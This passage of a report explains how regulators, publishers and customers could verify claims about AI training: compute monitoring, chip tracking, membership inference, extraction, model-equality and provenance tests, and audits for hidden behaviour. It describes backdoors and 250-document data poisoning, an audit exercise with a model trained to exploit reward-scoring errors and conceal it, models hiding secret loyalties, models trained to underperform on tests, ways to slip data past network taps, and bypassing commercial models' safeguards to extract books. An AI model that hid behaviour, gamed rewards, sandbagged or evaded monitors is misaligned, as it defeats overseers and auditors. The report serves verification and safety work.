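Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed having the chips record evidence of their own work. At random moments, each chip's firmware would pause the chip, copy the part of the model's weights in its memory and save a hash of the copy. The timing would be random because a developer who could predict it could swap in other weights just before each snapshot. The developer would keep the copies and, for every saved hash, would have to produce a training transcript that leads to the hashed weights.

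The developer has unlimited access to its chips and could tamper with the firmware, so inspectors would also examine a random sample of chips in person. They would check each chip's serial number, read its saved hashes and look for physical damage. Hiding a large run would mean altering the records on many chips, and inspectors would need to find only one altered chip.

Shavit gives a formula for how many chips inspectors would need to sample. It assumes that each chip saves a snapshot about once every ten days, and that inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of twice the limit within a month of its end. For Model M's 5,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 37 chips a year if the limit were 10²⁵ FLOP, about 380 if it were 10²⁴, and every chip seven or eight times a year if it were 10²².

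The formula gives about 232,000 inspections a year worldwide for a limit near 10²⁵ FLOP. Shavit assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimated that about 232 inspectors could do the work. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s by the end of 2025, so the world's stock of chips may pass Shavit's assumed total, equivalent to 30 million H100s, within a few years.

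The scheme is a design, and parts of it depend on unsolved problems. The firmware has to find the weights in the chip's memory and tell model training apart from other work, such as climate simulation. Until it can, Shavit would exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only chips the developer lets inspectors monitor. Many chips sold before 2023 lack the necessary security features. The scheme also needs a reliable test of transcripts, but Choi and colleagues' tests miss small additions of data. These misses matter less for enforcing a limit on compute, because a developer would have to hide a large part of the run to evade it.

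### A trusted processor beside the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a second processor, called a guarantee processor, next to each AI chip. Both would sit in a sealed enclosure that erases the signing keys if anyone opens it. All data and instructions would pass through the guarantee processor, so it could record what the chip did and sign statements about it. The design would be open source so that rival states could inspect it.

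Such processors could work together to show that a model took less than a stated amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure. They could also show that nobody had ever trained a model above a certain size on a particular set of chips, which would be direct evidence that no undeclared run took place on those chips. The owner could also have the processors block forbidden runs.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and to limit how complex the rules can be. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Even a perfect version would cover only the chips inside the enclosures.

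### Network taps

Baker and colleagues suggest attaching devices to the network to copy the traffic between chips, then comparing it with the traffic the declared jobs should have produced. The devices could be added to existing clusters, but the strongest versions would require new hardware next to the chips. Researchers also still have to show that the traffic can be used to prove a cluster did only the declared work. Both sides would also need a small, secure cluster for the analysis.

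Some people who design treaty verification think total compute is too coarse a measure, because a rule might concern what a model learned from or whether humans can follow its reasoning, and total compute reveals little about either. They would have network taps hash all traffic crossing the boundary of a group of chips, and let inspectors later demand a random sample of the original data. Inspectors could then check far more claims than they could with a FLOP figure, including some about training data. An agreement that only limited the size of training runs would not need so much detail.

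Inspectors would have trouble deciding where to draw the boundary. A few hundred chips can answer customers' questions without much contact with the rest of the cluster, so a tap around them would record little besides the questions and answers. Training needs heavy traffic among all the chips. The inspectors would have to put the boundary around the entire cluster or monitor its fastest internal links, probably by sampling. They would miss anything that happened inside the boundary, and a developer might try to send data past the taps by radio or through the power lines.

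### Power meters and slower connections

A power meter can help inspectors account for compute without access to code. By Epoch AI's figures for H100 servers, Model M's 5,000 chips would draw about 7 megawatts at full load and use about 8 gigawatt-hours during the declared run. If the meter showed similar consumption in a month when the developer reported no work, inspectors would have good reason to ask questions. Erben and colleagues suggest that EU regulators could compare declared compute with chip-hours inferred from energy use. The regulators would still have to work out how heavily the chips were used.

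Power readings don't easily show whether chips were training a model or running a finished one to answer requests, which is called inference. Scher and Thiergart judged, without running tests, that telling the two apart would be difficult if a state was trying to disguise the work, and easier if inspectors could briefly see the code and collect correctly labelled examples. Baker and colleagues regard suitable sensors, and the models needed to interpret their readings, as open research problems.

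Scher and Thiergart think limiting the connections between chips is more promising. Inspectors could allow groups of, say, 128 chips to communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with everything else. The slow connection could carry a model's answers, which take a few bytes per token, but it would be too slow for ordinary training, in which the chips exchange a correction for every weight at every step. For Model M, with 89 billion weights stored at two bytes each, that would be about 178 gigabytes per step. The method would require only minor changes to existing equipment, with inspectors on site to make sure nobody added cables. It may become less effective as researchers find ways to train with less communication, and a group of 128 chips could still do small training runs.

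### Chips that inspectors do not know about

Compute accounting works only if the verifier starts with a complete list of chips. If the host country has a second cluster in an unmarked building, the accounts for the first can still balance. Shavit's inspections, taps and power meters have the same weakness, because the verifier has to know where to use them.

Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Several smaller sites could train a model together, and each would be hard to notice. A few companies make the advanced chips, so inspectors could record new ones at the factory. For chips that already exist, owners would declare what they have, and inspectors would visit, count the chips and install cameras. These visits need the host's permission but no new technology.

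Later chips might report their own location by answering signed messages from servers in known places. A quick answer would show that the chip was near the server, because signals take time to travel. Someone who extracted the chip's signing key could fake its location. Smuggled chips and chips sold before the registry began are harder to deal with, because inspectors might not know that these chips are missing.

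A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a peak above 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Model M's cluster, at 5 × 10¹⁸, was a twentieth of that size, so the order would not have covered it. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could also ask chip sellers to disclose large sales, and cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing. Developers could avoid notice by splitting their work among several cloud companies. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments.

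Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably used less than half. An inspector with complete and accurate records from all five would probably still know nothing about most of the world's AI chips.

Satellite images and national electricity data may help to find a large site. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as supplements to the stronger methods. Model M's cluster would draw 7 megawatts, but so could an ordinary factory, so inspectors would need some other reason to visit the building.

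### People who know about the run

Employees can reveal a computing cluster that isn't on any list. An engineer who worked on a secret run knows where the chips are, and an accountant, or a driver who delivered the servers, may know enough to raise suspicion. Baker and colleagues note that there are precedents for both whistleblower programmes and interviews.

In interviews, inspectors look for inconsistencies between what people say and the records. If Model M's logs list no work in December but three engineers remember being on call that month, the inspectors know which records to request. Interviews can also explain puzzling measurements, such as a period of unusually low utilisation. But people can lie, especially when their government is listening, and a state can choose whom the inspectors meet. Better lie-detection technology might help, but governments could abuse it.

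Whistleblowers can come forward without waiting for an inspector to question them. The AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, and Erben and colleagues want secure reporting channels for employees of AI developers and cloud companies. Protection in one country does little for someone working on a secret military project in another. Intelligence agencies can reach some of those people and intercept some communications, but a state may be unwilling to show its evidence to others, who must then decide whether to believe its accusation.

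Automation could reduce the number of people who know about a run, and so the chance of a leak. Meta's staff had to step in far less often while training Llama 3 405B than they had for the much smaller OPT-175B. A developer that wanted to hide a run today might need only a smaller team, chosen for its discretion.

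## Testing the finished model

An outsider with no logs, informant or access to the cluster can still test the model itself. If Model M's developer publishes the weights, anyone can run them and see the probability the model gives to each possible next token. If the developer only sells access through an API, which lets programs send prompts to its servers, an outsider usually sees only the answers. Neither test relies on the developer's records, so false records can't distort the result.

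### Looking for traces of a document

A language model usually finds text from its training data slightly more predictable than similar text it has never seen. Membership inference uses this difference to judge whether a particular document was in the data. Some documents are easy to predict anyway, so a tester needs to know how predictable the document would have been if the developer had left it out. In the strongest tests, the tester estimates this by training reference models on data sets with and without the document.

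Training reference models takes a lot of compute, so most researchers tested large models with methods that need less, and these often did little better than guessing. To find out whether the methods caused these poor results, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random training document above a random document from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. When they trained each model on its data only once, as is common in large runs, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70.

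Even 0.70 is weak evidence about a single document. For one model, Hayes and colleagues found that 287 of the 1,000 documents the test marked most strongly as training data were not training data. Many verdicts could also change if the researchers retrained the model with a different random seed. The test worked better on models trained on the same data several times, reaching 0.80 after ten passes. It worked worse when a model of fixed size was trained on a very large data set. Model M would have been trained on about 170 tokens for each of its 89 billion weights, compared with 20 in the main experiments, so its traces of any one document are probably fainter.

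Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a cleaner experiment. They repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model, using the official data in the official order, but replaced 0.2 per cent of the data with their own documents. They had prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one of each pair, chosen at random. For reference, they used the official model, which was trained on the same data apart from the replacements.

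With this ideal reference, the AUC was 0.767 for documents the model had read once. But when the researchers set the threshold to flag 1 per cent of the documents they had left out, the test caught 3.8 per cent of those they had inserted. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of source raised this to 31 per cent. Tests without a reference model performed about as well as guessing.

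Suppose a newspaper tests 10,000 of its articles, 100 of which were in the model's training data. If the test detects 3.8 per cent of the articles that were in the training data and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it would correctly flag about four articles and wrongly flag about 99.

The newspaper could also mistake the effect of similar documents for the effect of its own articles. In the OLMo experiment, scientific papers that the researchers had left out of the training data still became more predictable, because the model had been trained on similar papers. This gain was nearly twice the additional gain from including a paper. If Model M predicts the newspaper's articles well, that may be because D contains other newspapers.

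Testing a collection works much better, because small differences add up. The table shows how many matched pairs a tester would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

| Reference model | Who could have it | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| The same run without the documents | Nobody outside such an experiment | 13 |
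| The same recipe and data in a different order | Someone who can repeat the final stage of training | 14 |
| A checkpoint from before the final stage | Anyone, if the developer publishes it | 87 |

These figures come from one small model and from documents placed where they were easiest to test. For each pair, the tester also needs a similar document that they know was not in the data. A regulator who could obtain earlier checkpoints and parts of D from Model M's developer might be able to run such a test, but the newspaper could not.

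### Why a high score is not proof

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that better tests would not solve the problem. To convince a judge, the newspaper has to show that its test would rarely accuse an innocent developer, so it needs to know how Model M would have scored if trained without the article. The only direct way to find out is to retrain Model M many times without the article, and the newspaper has neither the rest of the data nor the computing power.

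People have suggested substitutes for retraining, but the four researchers argue that all of them fail. The newspaper could compare its article with articles published after Model M's training ended, but those cover different events, which alone may make the model score them differently. Choosing articles from just before and just after the cut-off date reduces this difference, but it only helps with articles from those weeks, and the developer may have copied the newspaper's website a year earlier.

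The newspaper could also test whether the model assigns a higher probability to the published article than to unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random and could equally well have picked "Leo Osborne". A model trained without any of the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data included reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia entries about him. Publishing a text changes what other people write, and the developer may have trained on their writing instead of the text itself.

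OLMo's experimenters could estimate their false alarm rate because they controlled the training and chose the documents at random. A publisher can do something similar by planting random text in its pages before anyone copies them. Suppose the newspaper gives each article a random nine-digit number that nobody would quote, and later checks how predictable that number is to Model M compared with the other possible numbers. If the developer never used the article, the real number has a 1 per cent chance of ranking among the most predictable 1 per cent. The newspaper can calculate this without knowing anything else about the training. The method doesn't work for articles already published without a number, and the developer's data cleaning might remove the numbers.

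### What verbatim reproduction shows

The strongest evidence available that a model was trained on a particular piece of ordinary text is a long passage that it reproduces word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave 14 models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that each would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1 per cent. This test is demanding because a model that gave every token a probability of about 87 per cent would only just pass.

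They repeated this throughout 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that Meta used to train its Llama models. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, but hardly any of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta. On average it had memorised about 0.6 per cent of the passages in the collection.

They also tested the method on books that a model could not have learned from. For four books published after the Llama models finished training, it flagged only copyright notices and well-known quotations. They then tried the method on Phi 4, whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. In one copyrighted book, the method flagged four short passages that are widely copied online, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

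Long matches therefore show that the text was in the training data, but not which copy the developer used. If Model M reproduced a newspaper article, the developer could reply that the article came from a copy someone else had posted on a website in D. The match would still disprove a claim that D contained none of the newspaper's articles. If Model M reproduced none of them, that would be only weak evidence that they were not in D. Llama, for example, reproduced almost none of *Sandman Slim*, although the book was in its training data.

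Products sold through an API are harder to test, since the developer may have trained the model to refuse requests to reproduce its training text or may filter its answers. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover 11 books still in copyright from four commercial models in 2025, as reported in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). In most experiments they got 10 per cent of the book or less. For the first Harry Potter book, their best results ranged from 4 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 96 per cent with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They first had to get round the safeguards on both models. The method differed between models, so these figures don't show which developer used the book more.

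Counting short matches can overstate how much of a text a model has memorised. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) criticised a paper that claimed to recover up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books. Its researchers counted any run of five matching words, although the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. They also pooled about 100 times as much generated text as each book contained, and prompted the models with detailed summaries of the passages they wanted to recover. Cooper accepts that the paper also found some genuine matches hundreds of words long, but wrote publicly because people preparing lawsuits wanted to cite the larger figures.

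### Checking which model an API is running

A customer who uses Model M through an API has no file to hash. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test for this case. The customer sends about 25 prompts to both the API and a trusted copy of the model, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from each source. The test compares the answers character by character or token by token. If the API's answers differ from the trusted copy's more than answers from the same source differ from each other, the API is probably running something else.

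In trials, the test typically detected a changed model, such as one the researchers had compressed or fine-tuned, 77 per cent of the time. It nearly always detected a switch to an unrelated model, but it caught only about three-quarters of switches between some members of the Llama family. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 gave different answers from those produced by Meta's published weights. Each check cost less than a dollar.

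If Model M's weights are private, the customer has no trusted copy to test against, but it could save a few hundred answers in March and compare them with answers to the same prompts in June. This test might reveal that the developer had installed a compressed copy in May, though it would have trouble detecting mild compression, such as from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It also wouldn't show why the developer made the change.

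Honest companies may serve the same model with different standing instructions, repetition penalties or temperatures (the setting that controls how random the answers are). *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, reports that the test by Gao and colleagues detected nothing once its threshold was raised to allow for such choices. The company was trying to catch providers that use a cheaper model for only one request in ten.

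The company's own method uses the weights of the advertised model to measure how surprising each answer is. It then adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers and counts those that are still unusual. With 200 requests, false alarms stayed below 7 per cent on 26 services that appeared honest, and the method caught the one-in-ten substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never caught the substitution. The company adapted the rival tests itself, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

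A provider that expects a test can prepare for it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists several ways to do this, such as recognising the test prompts and sending them to the advertised model. *Real Money, Fake Models*, a 2026 study of unofficial resellers, found that some resellers' models did not match the official ones they advertised. It also warns that passing an equality test doesn't certify that a provider is honest, because the test covers only the answers the customer collected.

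### Tracing a model to its parent

If a verifier doubts the developer's claim that Model M was trained from random weights, they can look for signs that it descends from a particular existing model. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes checking whether the two models' outputs match more often than Model M's outputs match those of unrelated control models. If they don't, the result is inconclusive and doesn't prove the developer's claim.

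A stronger test uses the order of the training data. Models retain text from late in training better than text from early in training. If Model M predicts documents from late in a suspected parent's training better than documents from early in it, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) applied this test to more than 40 models fine-tuned from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong match arising by chance was about one in 100 million or less. The tester needs the suspected parent's training data and its order, which few developers publish.

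Two models trained on the same data can resemble each other even if neither descends from the other. To check whether this causes false alarms, *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) trained two models of the same design on the same data, but with different random starting weights and the data in a different order. One of its tests, which compares weights, did not wrongly link them. *Stemma* (2026) needs only answers from the suspect model, but assumes the model's provider has not altered the model or its interface to evade the test.

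A dispute in South Korea shows how hard it is to draw conclusions from similar weights. In January 2026 the head of the start-up Sionic AI claimed that Upstage's Solar Open was a modified copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model. Upstage had entered Solar Open in a government programme for models built from scratch. The claim rested on closely matching values in one small group of weights. Other engineers replied that these weights look alike in many unrelated models, which a comparison with controls would have shown. Within days, Upstage opened its training logs and checkpoints at a public session, and the accuser apologised.

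Upstage could settle the matter quickly because it had kept records of its training. Tests on a finished model can support an accusation that it was derived from a particular earlier model, but they can't show that it wasn't derived from any, since the earlier model might be private.

### Hidden behaviour

A verifier can disprove the claim that Model M has no concealed behaviour by finding a prompt that makes it write insecure code. Even a million harmless answers would not prove the claim, because the behaviour may depend on a phrase that nobody has tried. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word phrases, and trying them all at a million prompts per second would take about ten billion years.

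Testers don't have to search blindly, and they can look inside the weights. But in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that in some cases no practical search can succeed. They studied supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and showed two things:

- Someone who trains any such model can give it a hidden behaviour that nobody can detect in practice by sending it inputs and reading the outputs.
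- For certain simple models, which learn from a layer of fixed random numbers, the behaviour remains undetectable even to someone with the weights and the training data.

Both results assume that standard cryptography is secure. The dishonest trainer holds a secret key, and finding the behaviour without that key would be as hard as forging a digital signature. The result about weights does not cover language models like Model M, so an auditor who has Model M's weights may still be able to find a backdoor, though there is no general guarantee of this.

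For the simple models, the dishonest trainer can use the prescribed data and procedure and tamper only with the random numbers. The model would then contain the hidden behaviour even though the record of its data and steps was accurate. Deriving the random seed from the data, as in Proof-of-Training-Data, would leave a developer much less room to do this.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that such results have a limit. If an attacker can influence a model only through labelled examples in its training data, the training process has learned from those examples which inputs trigger the backdoor. A defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples could repeat the process and learn the same rule. The paper is a single-author preprint, with supporting experiments on four language models. An auditor of Model M would not have such examples,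 though, and the argument does not cover a developer who edits the weights directly.

An attacker may need very little data. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make language models produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The number was roughly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the larger model was trained on about 20 times as much data. The poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the larger model's training text. The researchers chose a harmless behaviour, and nobody knows whether the number stays constant for much larger models or more complicated behaviours.

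If 250 such pages were among the web pages in D, Model M's developer could keep accurate and complete records without knowing about them.

### Audits with a known answer

Auditors can't tell how often they miss hidden behaviour in real models, so researchers have tested them on models deliberately trained to hide something. In March 2025, Anthropic described an exercise in which one group trained a model to exploit errors in the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four other teams then investigated the model without being told about this behaviour. The three teams that had the weights and the training data identified it. The fourth, which could only send prompts through an API, did not.

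The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but it comes from only four teams and one model. The three successful teams also had the training data, which most outside auditors would not get. All four teams knew they were taking part in an exercise, while an auditor of Model M would not know whether there was anything to find.

*AuditBench*, a benchmark from early 2026, gives auditors 56 more models to practise on. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, that it does not reveal when asked. In the benchmark's tests, an AI agent investigated the models with different tools. The agent did best with tools that only send prompts, and tools for examining a model's internals helped less consistently. The agent's success also depended strongly on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model.

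These two results are compatible because a human team with the training data can search it for suspicious documents, which the agent's prompting tools cannot do. But an auditor who passes Model M can claim only that methods which find certain planted behaviours found none in it. If the developer has concealed a behaviour in a way that no benchmark covers, the auditor's past success is weak evidence that they would find it.

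### What ability reveals about compute

Test scores are even weaker evidence about compute. DeepSeek-V3 did at least as well as Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the compute, so a high score for Model M would not show that its developer had understated its compute. The test questions might also have been in D, which would raise the score without making the model more capable.

A low score doesn't clear the developer either. The developer could have trained the model to do badly on well-known tests, or testers could have failed to find the prompts that bring out its full ability.

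Counting the weights gives a firmer starting point. Model M has 89 billion, so its training would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at about 19 trillion tokens. The developer declared 15 trillion, but the weights do not record how many tokens were used in training.
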